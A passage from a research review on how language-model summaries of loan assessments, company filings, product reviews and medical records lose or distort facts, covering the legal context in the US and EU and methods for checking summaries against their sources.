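| Simple request → context request | Claude | −8.8 (−14.6 to −3.1) | −4.0 (−9.8 to 1.7) |
| Simple request → audit | Gemini | −12.7 (−19.0 to −6.3) | −5.4 (−10.4 to −0.3) |
| Simple request → audit | Claude | −11.2 (−17.0 to −5.1) | −4.7 (−10.4 to 1.0) |
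| Context request → audit | Gemini | −1.0 (−5.7 to 3.7) | −3.7 (−8.8 to 1.0) |
| Context request → audit | Claude | −2.4 (−7.1 to 2.4) | −0.7 (−4.4 to 3.0) |

Asking for context clearly helped with filings, but its effect on calls was not significant with either decision model. With five ranges of return instead of three, it made no difference to calls. This fits the earlier finding that summaries of calls had lost less context to begin with.

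For filings, the audit was significantly better than the simple request. Lee and colleagues say the same for calls, but this holds only with Gemini. The audit was never significantly better than the context request alone. With Gemini, the agent's choice also led to fewer flips than a random choice between the same two summaries, by 3.7 points for calls (barely significant) and 2.0 points for filings (not significant).

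The audit is cheap in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues spent $9.07 on it for the filings, about three cents each, compared with $8.06 for the context request. For calls, it cost about twice as much as the context request. The audit's small added benefit for filings is a better reason to hesitate than its cost, because nearly all of the measured improvement came from changing the prompt. Even with the audit, about one decision in five flipped, roughly three times the baseline.

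### How far the results apply to people and loans

No human investor took part in the main test. A person might notice that a summary gives no reason for a rise in revenue and look it up, which the decision models could not do. An analyst who follows the company may already know the missing context. But a busy reader may skip some of the 20 bullets that a model would read in full. Lee and colleagues accept that the results need checking against human judgement.

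The summaries were also extremely short. At 4% of the original length, a summary of an average Chinese loan assessment would be about eight words long. A bank that shortens such an assessment by half should lose much less information. The test is more relevant to large commercial loan files, where a committee might receive a one-page summary of several dozen pages.

A flip can make a decision better or worse. The main test compared each decision with the one from the full source, not with what happened to the share price, and the full source may have led the model to the wrong decision. Wu and colleagues' rewritten loan texts improved one measure of default prediction but worsened another.

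Lee and colleagues used real returns in a case study on a commercial product that forecasts share prices. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of companies by their returns in the next quarter. Audited summaries raised this correlation by 8.3% compared with the full documents and by 23.8% compared with simple summaries. Simple summaries therefore lowered it by about 12.5% compared with the full documents.

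This evidence is much weaker than the main test. Lee and colleagues give only relative changes, without the correlations or confidence intervals. An 8.3% rise could mean that a correlation went from 0.050 to 0.054, and with about 100 companies and three quarters of data, chance could produce a difference that small. They do not name the product, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Several members of the team work for companies with an interest in financial AI, including LinqAlpha, LG AI Research, J.P. Morgan Chase and BlackRock, which is another reason to want an independent test.

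### An experiment with human readers

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether model summaries change people's decisions. They recruited 70 people online. The participants chose between two manufacturers of household products such as water filters, electric kettles and video doorbells, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*.

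Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people chose a product 83.7% of the time after reading a model's summary of a customer review, compared with 52.3% after reading the original. The original reviews were neutral or negative, but the summaries made them sound positive. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the product after reading the summary.

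The paper reports that people were 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60%. The baseline of 52.3% is also close to the even split expected if people had no preference between two manufacturers. The experiment may therefore measure which product people would choose more than whether they would spend money at all.

The effect is too large to be explained by the small sample. In their replies to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues give a chi-squared statistic of 78. If each condition had the same number of choices, that implies about 690 choices, or ten per person. The test treats these choices as independent, although one person's choices probably resemble each other. Even if each person's ten choices carried only as much information as one, the statistic would still be about 8, which is significant at the 1% level.

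The cause of the effect is less certain. The summaries differed from the original reviews in length and polish as well as tone, and people may simply like short, clear descriptions. Comparing the altered summaries with model summaries that kept the original tone would have separated these explanations. One reviewer also objected that the study did not compare models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their results can't show which would be worse.

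### How often summaries change the tone

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the experiment used summaries with extreme changes. The result is therefore the effect of a bad summary, not an average one. Estimating the overall effect on readers also requires knowing how common such changes are.

Alessa and colleagues measured how often summarising changes a text's sentiment label, using 1,000 electronics reviews and 1,000 media interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.4% of cases on average. The six summarisers, all weak by the standards of late 2026, were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models, the largest of which was Google's Gemma 3 27B.

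Most of these changes did not make a product sound better. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of each change for four of the models:

| Change in product reviews | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Neutral or negative to positive | 3.7–4.0% |
| Positive to neutral | 6.2–21.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 2.8–6.9% |
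| Positive or neutral to negative | 0.7–2.6% |

The most common change was from positive to neutral, which does not match ScienceBlog's claim that the models lean positive. If 4% of summaries made a review sound positive and each raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points, the average increase across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. Changes in the other direction would offset some of that increase.

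In lending, a small average effect can hide costly individual cases. If a summary makes one bad application in 25 look good, the bank may lose the full amount of that loan and need the profit from many sound loans to cover it.

Some of the measured changes are probably false alarms. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, about 15% of pairs with no real change would appear to have one, which is close to the 14.5–16% that Alessa and colleagues found for three of the models on product reviews. The errors are probably related, because a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is hard to classify, so the rate of false alarms should be below 15%.

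In one printed example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage, battery and speakers, and decided to return it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, which counted as a change. But the summary correctly reported that the customer was returning the tablet, and many readers would have called the original review negative too and seen no change.

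Telling a model to preserve the tone had little effect. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment. The share of summaries that changed the tone fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews. None of the 18 remedies they tried worked for every model and type of text.

### Experiments on larger purchases and on understanding

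*When AI Disclosure Backfires* examined a more expensive decision in a nine-month randomised experiment, from November 2024 to August 2025, on an Asian website that sells cars for about $62,000 on average. The researchers divided customers between seven conditions. Six showed a summary of other buyers' reviews, and these summaries differed in the label that identified their source and in how they presented positive and negative points. The seventh showed no summary.

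This design can follow real customers from the product page to a dealer and then to a purchase, which a survey about kettles can't do. But with this control group, researchers can only measure the effect of adding a summary to a website. To find out whether the summary leads to the same decision as the reviews behind it, they would also need a group that had read those reviews in full.

*ReLay* (2026) studied how well people understood model-written summaries of research abstracts, but not what they decided after reading them. All participants read fixed summaries first and then used a version that let them interact with a model, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between the two.

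## How an error in a summary reaches a lending decision

Several people at a bank handle the same file, and any of them might catch a mistake in a summary, depending largely on which documents they can see. The experiments on company reports and product reviews did not follow a summary through this process.

### The path of a loan file

After a model summarises the officer's assessment, an underwriter reads the summary, or a scoring program takes figures from it, and the bank approves or refuses the loan. A refused applicant may receive reasons. If the bank approves the loan, reviewers check it from time to time, and its data may later be used to build a new scoring program.

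| Step | Who could notice an error | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's assessment | The officer's manager | The documents behind the figures |
| Model's summary | The officer | The summary, before the underwriter gets it |
| Underwriting | The underwriter | The original assessment |
| Automatic scoring | Staff who check the input data | The source of each value |
| Final decision | A second approver or a committee | The original assessment as well as the memo |
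| Reasons for refusal | The applicant | The facts and figures the bank relied on |
| Monitoring | A credit reviewer or auditor | The original assessment and the summary the underwriter used |
| Reuse as data | The team building the new scoring program | A label on every value that came from a model |

The loan officer has the best chance of spotting an error, because they have met the borrower and remember the late payments. But they can only do this if the bank sends the summary back to them. An officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan may also have little reason to correct a flattering summary.

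A scoring program can't check whether a figure is reliable, and an income field containing 68,000 has no place for the word "unverified". *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that supervisors from the European Central Bank and national authorities held with 13 banks, and says that these banks mainly used decision trees for credit scoring. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds $65,000, so a changed figure can send a borrower down a different branch. Only a few of the banks said they applied their data management standards effectively to AI models.

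People may also assume that someone else has checked the text. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, says supervisors still find responsibility for AI split between IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions. An underwriter may think the loan officer approved a summary, while the officer expects the underwriter to compare it with the file.

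### A missing word and a debt limit

Suppose a bank has this rule, which is only an illustration: annual debt payments may not exceed 36% of annual income. The applicant in the invented record pays $1,900 a month, or $22,800 a year. The result depends on how much of the applicant's income the bank counts:

| Income counted | Debt payments as a share of income | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (verified income only) | 38.0% | Refuse |
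| $64,000 (plus half the unverified income) | 35.6% | Approve |
| $68,000 (plus all the unverified income) | 33.5% | Approve |

A bank that counts only verified income would refuse the loan if it used the officer's assessment. If it used a summary that had lost the word "unverified", it would count $68,000 and approve the loan. A bank that counts half of any unverified income would approve the loan with or without the error. For simplicity, the rule leaves out repayments on the new loan, which a real rule would probably include.

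An underwriter who repeated the calculation would find nothing wrong, because $22,800 is 33.5% of $68,000. To catch the error, the underwriter would need either the officer's wording or the income documents, which total only $60,000.

The same overstatement of income would be harmless for most applicants. It raises income by 13%, so it wrongly qualifies only people whose debt payments are really between 36% and 40.8% of their income. Applicants below this range already qualify, and the error is too small to qualify those above it. The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on how many applicants fall in this range as well as on how often the model makes the mistake.

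The officer's assessment also lets the underwriter ask for an exception to the rule instead of refusing the loan, supported by the guarantor the officer wanted. The summary makes an exception seem unnecessary and doesn't mention a guarantor, so the bank lends without either safeguard. The bank may discover this only when the borrower stops paying and it has no guarantor to pursue.

The wrong figure can also cause problems after approval. If a reviewer verifies the income again a year later and finds $60,000, it will seem to have fallen by 12%, and the bank may worry about a decline that never happened. If the borrower defaults and the bank trains its next scoring program on the file, the default will count against future applicants whose debts really are 33.5% of their income.

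### An invented risk

A summary can also cause a wrong refusal. In a second invented case, the applicant has a verified income of $60,000 and pays $1,500 a month on debts, which is 30% of income. The officer notes that a supplier claimed $15,000 from the shop last year but has withdrawn the claim. The bank asks the model for reasons not to lend, and the model writes, "The shop faces a $15,000 claim from a supplier."

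The underwriter adds the $15,000 to this year's debt payments. The total of $33,000 is 55% of income, and the bank refuses the loan. ChatGPT made a similar change in Wu and colleagues' study when it presented an officer's cautious stock valuation as a risk.

The applicant could correct this error immediately if the bank mentioned the claim. Otherwise, the bank will probably never discover it, because a refused loan leaves no repayment record to show that the applicant would have paid. A wrongly approved loan may end in default, and someone may then look at the file. A bank that judges its summaries only by its losses will therefore miss the errors that lead it to refuse good applicants.

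### Pilots and routine use

How often lenders face these risks depends on how many decisions already rest on model-written text. The public evidence is clearer about scoring than about summaries:

| Evidence | Use of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Drafting credit assessments and memos | Trials |
| IACPM and McKinsey | Summarising information and drafting memos for credit decisions | Testing, with some wider use |
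| ECB data, cited by Machado | AI of any kind, at more than 85% of large banks | In use |
| Singh and colleagues | Credit scoring and fraud detection | In use |

Machado says banks are deploying generative AI mainly in IT operations, legal and document analysis, and work with customers, including internal knowledge tools. Credit memos are not listed, although document analysis could include some summarising of loan files. The 85% figure covers every kind of AI, so it isn't the share of banks that use AI to summarise loan files.

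Industry reports suggest that commercial lenders are moving beyond trials. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) describes a pilot at a Pennsylvania bank where commercial loans typically took 30 to 60 days to close. The bank's parent company said it was scaling the process. EY's *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) describes a global bank that used AI to review loan documents faster and more accurately, though EY is a consultancy promoting its own work. Neither faster closing nor better document review shows how faithfully a model summarises an officer's assessment.

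Machado also warns that banks often buy generative AI from the same few providers. If several lenders use the same model to summarise their files, an applicant could meet the same error at each of them. Applying to a second lender would then protect the applicant less than it does when different people read the file.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain refusals. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. These rules also cover businesses with annual revenue of $1 million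 or less, though the lender may give notice somewhat differently. Larger businesses have weaker rights to an explanation.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This requirement concerns how the lender made the decision, so a lender can meet it and still repeat a false fact. If the underwriter in the second invented case refused the loan because of debts, "excessive obligations in relation to income" would be an accurate reason, even though $15,000 of those obligations did not exist.

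That phrase comes from the regulation's sample form. The lender doesn't have to add the figures or explain how the factor counted against the applicant. An applicant who reads it may believe the bank has a strict limit, and has no way of knowing that the bank used $33,000 instead of $18,000. A notice that mentioned the supplier's claim would be much more useful.

American consumers can dispute errors in their credit reports under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That right covers information held by credit bureaus and similar agencies, so it would not normally help with a mistake in a memo that a bank wrote for its own use. Regulation B requires a lender to explain its decision only when it takes action against the applicant, so it does not prompt approved applicants to look for errors.

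### Accuracy and correction in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European data protection law, applies to the text itself. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies even if nobody complains, so it covers both the overstated income in the first invented case and the false claim in the second.

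Under the GDPR, a person can ask a bank for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. The bank normally has one month to respond. The person can also have incomplete data filled in, so an applicant could ask the bank to add that the supplier withdrew its claim. While the bank checks a disputed fact, the person can ask it to restrict its use of the data. If the bank has shared the data, it generally has to tell the recipients about a correction. These rights apply to people, including sole traders, but not to companies.

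Accuracy under the GDPR is closer to truth than to faithfulness to a source, so a summary that correctly repeats an officer's mistake still contains inaccurate data. Opinions are harder to judge. In *Nowak* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data and that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. By the same reasoning, an applicant probably can't make a bank delete an officer's sincere doubts just by disagreeing with them. But if a summary changes "appears honest" to "is dishonest", the applicant has a good argument that it misreports the officer's opinion.

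These rights let an applicant get more detail than an American refusal notice gives, but the applicant has to ask for it. Correcting the data doesn't automatically reverse the decision. If a decision with significant effects is fully automated, the GDPR generally gives the applicant the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a reviewer who works from the same faulty summary could easily reach the same decision.

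### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, unless it is used to detect fraud. The requirements for these systems include accuracy, record keeping and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

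These requirements do not apply yet. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems. A system that a private bank puts into service before then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could avoid the requirements for years by leaving its scoring system's design alone.

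The Act is less clear about whether a program that only summarises loan files counts as high-risk. It exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment, as long as they do not pose a significant risk. A program that moves an officer's text into a new template might qualify. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating things such as a person's finances or reliability. A summary that calls someone's repayment history "strong" looks more like an evaluation, especially if the underwriter sees nothing else. This is an interpretation, since the Act does not mention loan summaries.

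The classification also affects what an applicant can find out. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. If a summariser isn't classified as high-risk, the applicant can't use this right to learn that a model wrote the text the underwriter read. The GDPR's rules on accuracy and correction would still apply.

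### Documented errors in medicine and social work

The incidents below come from health care and social work, not lending. Patients can often read their own records, but few loan applicants see the memo behind the decision, so similar errors in lending could easily remain hidden.

A model-written summary in a London patient's medical record apparently led to him being invited to a screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the man, who was in his mid-twenties, had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary, generated by Anima Health's tool Annie, falsely recorded chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with doses of drugs for him to take. It placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", which suggests that the model had produced a typical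 hospital letter instead of misreading the real one.

A member of staff noticed the mistakes before filing the summary but, according to a health service representative, became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The error came to light when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. The representative called it a one-off human error, while another health service worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both may be right about this case, but the second explanation is more useful for preventing another, because a reviewer who has more wrong summaries to correct will save the wrong version more often.

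The nurse could ask the patient directly, which an underwriter usually can't do. Other patients have found errors themselves in notes by AI scribes, which record consultations and write them up. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, includes several accounts of patients who noticed mistakes that their clinicians had missed. One patient recognised a wrong diagnosis partly because they worked in health care. Healthwatch collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so the stories do not show how common such errors are. It also says that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

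Some of the errors resemble ones that could occur in a loan file. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a summary that left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Like the missing guarantor, the instruction was something a person had to act on, and nothing in the summary showed that it was missing. But scribes can also mishear speech, which is not a risk when a model summarises a written assessment.

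The auditor general of Ontario, Canada, found that nine of 20 AI scribes invented information in simulated consultations, such as referrals for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). These figures count products that made an error during testing, not the share of notes with errors. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported that users did not have to confirm they had checked the notes, and that the auditor recommended making this mandatory. The responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions, but that is little protection if the doctor relies on a note that nobody has checked.

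Staff catch some serious errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft note that contained the invented line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts, according to Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute warned social workers they could face professional or legal consequences for errors that remain in their notes.

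These errors were easier to catch than most of those in the invented loan summary. A cardiologist knows that chemotherapy is outside their field, and a social worker would probably remember a conversation about suicide. An underwriter who has never met the applicant can't check an income of $68,000 from memory. Errors may also become harder to catch as models improve. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about employees who stop noticing mistakes because the model is usually right.

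Careful checking also takes some of the time that banks hope to save. The Global Government Forum article argues that employers should protect the time saved by AI so that social workers can spend it reviewing the output. With savings like those in the Hong Kong trials, an underwriter could spend an hour comparing the memo with the file and the bank would still save most of a day. If the bank fills that hour with more applications, errors are more likely to get through.

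## Ways to check a rewrite and reduce its errors

Programs can do some of the comparison between a rewrite and its source record, which gives reviewers more time for the errors that programs miss. A bank can also prevent some errors by limiting what the model may write.

Switching to a newer model does not remove the need for checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites Vectara's leaderboard as of 22 October 2026, a later version than the one DEV.co described. The latest models from the four leading American developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

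### Comparing figures, names and dates

The simplest check is a program that lists every figure, name and date in both texts, converts them to a common format and reports anything that appears in only one. For the invented loan summary, it would report that the income of $68,000 appears only in the summary, and that $60,000 and $8,000 appear only in the officer's assessment.

The program does not check what a figure refers to. If the summary attributes the guarantor's $85,000 income to the applicant, the program reports nothing because both texts contain $85,000. It would also flag a correctly calculated figure, such as debts at 38% of income, unless it could repeat the calculation.

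Exact matching works poorly for facts expressed in words. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, built so that one summary contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. A quarter of the facts were quantities, and most of the others were qualifications or reasons for decisions. Exact matching distinguished the two kinds of summary with an AUC of 0.512, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

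### Testing each claim against the source

A claim checker splits the rewrite into individual claims and checks whether the source record supports each one. It should flag "strong repayment history", because the assessment reports two late payments.

The main public test of these checkers, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It uses this measure:

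Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

In November 2026, the best systems scored about 79.5% at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, according to Hobbs and Hinson. Guessing would score 50%. Two commercial models they tested each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones.

Those rates would produce many false alarms in a bank. Suppose 2% of the claims in a set of loan memos are unsupported, which is the upper end of the rate of contradicted claims that Luo and colleagues found in investment memos. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

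| Claims | Checker accepts | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| 980 supported | 872 | 108 |
| 20 unsupported | 7 | 13 |

Only about one flag in nine would be correct, and a third of the errors would go unflagged. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

The checkers did worse on full news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, which is closer to a bank's task. The six systems with the best overall results scored 63.9% to 67.8% on these articles. Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored 76.5%. It splits each claim into parts, has several models check them, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that built the system, but they fixed its design before the test and ran the test only once.

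Combining three models was not clearly better than using the strictest one alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination scored 80.0% and the strictest model scored 79.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The combination rejected fewer true claims but missed more false ones.

Small models can work as checkers. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes one with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that scored 78.1% on the same test, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o. A bank could probably run a model of this size on its own computers. However, one way of training it produced a version that tended to accept any claim reusing the document's phrasing. Such a checker could easily pass a sentence copied from a loan assessment with one figure changed, so the comparison of figures is worth running as well.

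### Why checking claims cannot reveal an omission

A claim check tests only what the rewrite states, so it misses omissions. If the summary leaves out the guarantor, the checker has no claim about a guarantor to test. Deleting a doubtful claim can even improve the rewrite's precision, because it removes a claim that might have failed the check.

To find omissions, a checker has to list the facts in the source record, look for each one in the rewrite, and decide which of the missing facts matter. The last step is the hardest because every summary leaves something out.

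In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' past summaries from 5,000 hospital admissions to train a program to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. For each new summary, the program picks the 100 most important sentences in the notes. A language model then checks whether the summary covers them, and the system lists any sentences it leaves out.

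Two doctors reviewed the system's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed ten from a second system, in which GPT-5 mini judged importance directly:

| Result | Importance learned from clinicians | Importance judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one doctor | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Confirmed by both doctors | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

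These percentages measure how often a suspected omission was real, not how many omissions the system missed. To count the missed ones, the doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences for each admission. They saw only suspected omissions, each with an explanation written by a model, which may have made them more likely to agree that the omission was real.

A bank could train a similar program on memos that its officers wrote before it adopted language models. The program would also learn the officers' bad habits. If they seldom mentioned that a borrower depended on one customer, it would rank that fact as unimportant.

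Asking a model what is missing seems less reliable. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at detecting missing text and did worse when less was missing. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested whether a summary contained a particular fact by changing that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring whether a language model then gave the summary a lower probability. The probability should fall further if the summary contains the fact. This method gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 with four models, but only about 0.6 after the researchers allowed for the effect of harmless rewording. A user must also choose which fact to test, so the method cannot search a loan file for omissions by itself.

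### Asking the same questions of both texts

Another way to check a rewrite is to generate questions, answer them once from the source record and once from the rewrite, and compare the answers. If the questions come from the rewrite, the check covers only the claims the rewrite makes. Questions based on the source can also reveal omissions.

A bank could also use a fixed list of questions. For example, the answer to "Does the recommendation depend on a condition?" is "yes, a guarantor" in the officer's assessment but "no" in the invented summary. But if the list has no question about how secure the income is, the check will miss the dependence on one customer.

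*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several checkers with human ratings of faithfulness. It used English summaries of six kinds of document, including news, government reports and meetings. The table shows how well each checker's scores correlated with the human ratings.

| Checker | Method | Lowest to highest | Average |
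|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 0.33–0.53 | 0.43 |
| MiniCheck | Testing claims | 0.36–0.75 | 0.52 |
| AlignScore | Testing whether the source supports the text | 0.28–0.73 | 0.57 |
| G-Eval | Model judge | 0.37–0.67 | 0.51 |
| FineSurE | Model judge | 0.42–0.70 | 0.59 |

The question-based checker had the lowest average, but it dates from 2022, and a current model would probably write and answer the questions better. The human ratings also did not cover omissions, so this comparison does not test how well questions based on the source detect them, which is the main advantage of such questions.

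The six figures for FineSurE in this comparison are doubtful. They are lower than the correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 that the paper reports for FineSurE on English summaries elsewhere. They are also identical, in a different order, to those it reports for Chinese summaries, so they may be in the wrong place.

### Similarity scores

A very low similarity score could show that a model summarised the wrong borrower's file, but these scores barely change when a rewrite alters a figure or drops a hedge.

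In tests by Min and colleagues, the correlation between BERTScore and human ratings of faithfulness ranged from −0.16 to 0.11 for English summaries, so a bank should not use such a score to approve individual summaries.

### Model judges

A model judge can catch errors that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence, such as a reversed comparison. The errors it misses depend partly on its instructions.

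To help human annotators, Min and colleagues had one model defend each summary sentence, a second attack it and a third give a provisional verdict. Under its guidelines, the third model can treat a sentence as faithful even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details in the source. The sentence can also use broader terms, as long as it keeps the original meaning. A judge following these rules might accept "recommended for approval" as a summary even though the officer recommended approval only with a guarantor.

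Other researchers define faithfulness differently. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful text not to "omit crucial information". A bank that buys a checking tool should therefore ask what the tool's faithfulness score includes.

Min and colleagues measure omissions separately, using completeness, the share of key facts that a summary contains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English summaries scored 89% for faithfulness but only 53% for completeness. The faithfulness score alone would not show that the summaries left out almost half the key facts.

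Judges do better with specific questions. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model score each text on a list of criteria, then used a small program to combine the scores into one verdict. They trained this program on English examples and tested it in other languages:

| Method, using Qwen3 235B | Answers based on documents | News summaries |
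|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Debate between models | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| Separate criteria | 81.6% | 74.9% |

The figures are average balanced accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the labelled English examples, which the judge with one overall question did not have. The debate did worse than a single question, so more elaborate procedures are not necessarily more accurate.

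Models used as judges can also be biased about their own writing. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other models did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. Using a different model as the judge avoids this bias, though both models may still make the same mistake.

### Human review

Accuracy figures for automatic checks rely on human labels, which also contain errors. Most collections of labelled summaries have one human verdict for each whole summary. In principle, a single unsupported sentence should make the verdict "unfaithful".

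Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections, then compared the human verdicts with the lowest and the average sentence scores. If a summary has two good sentences and one bad one, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.67. In two collections, the human verdicts matched the average better than the lowest score for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

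The researchers also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator checked 78 of the rejected sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful.

This result could mean that people average their judgements of the sentences, or that they overlooked the bad one. Either way, an underwriter who approves a memo as a whole could let through a false statement about income because everything else is right. Even within single sentences, Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims in some that people had marked as faithful. A reviewer should therefore check each claim separately, especially when a sentence gives an income, its source and whether anyone verified it.

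Paraphrases seem particularly hard to judge. In the human ratings that Alam and colleagues collected, raters agreed least on paraphrases (0.73, compared with 0.84 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paraphrases came from scientific papers, but reviewers of loan texts may also disagree about when new wording changes the meaning.

Showing reviewers a model's verdict can make them less careful. Min and colleagues had two specialists recheck sentences from an earlier collection, in which annotators had seen a single model's verdict. The annotators' balanced accuracy was 80.1%, and 95% of their mistakes matched the model's verdict. Balanced accuracy was 92.8% in a newer collection, where annotators saw arguments on both sides with references to numbered sentences in the source. The two collections contain different texts, so the arguments may not explain the whole difference.

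Flagging possible errors can still help reviewers. *CARE* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews in which a tool that did this for medical summaries raised the coverage of omissions during review from 50.4% to 79.0%, without adding review time. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which means much of the improvement depended on the tool.

### Fixed fields, source pointers and copied figures

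Instead of asking for free text, a bank can have a model fill in fixed fields and give the location of the supporting passage for each one. For the invented assessment, part of the result could look like this:

| Field | Value | Passage in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Verified income | $60,000 a year | Sentence 3 |
| Unverified income | About $8,000 | Sentence 4 |
| Condition for approval | Guarantor | Sentence 9 |
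| Loan term | Not stated | None |

A form's fields make omissions easier to see. If the field for the condition for approval is empty, a reviewer knows what to look for, whereas nothing in a paragraph shows that a condition was left out. But this helps only with facts that have a field. An officer's unusual observation may not fit any of them, so the form also needs a field for other concerns.

A pointer to the source passage lets the reviewer check a value without searching the whole file. A program can confirm that the passage exists and contains the figure, but not that the model interpreted the passage correctly. For example, the model could enter the guarantor's income as the applicant's and point to the sentence that contains the figure. Pointers can also be wrong, as Guo and colleagues found when software lost the structure of tables in company filings.

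A program can then insert the figures. The model writes "The applicant has a verified income of VERIFIED_INCOME", and the program replaces the last word with the amount from the checked field. This prevents the model from miscopying the figure or adding the two incomes together. The model can still choose the wrong field, and an error in a field will appear wherever the program uses that field. A program should also do any calculations, using a formula the bank has approved.

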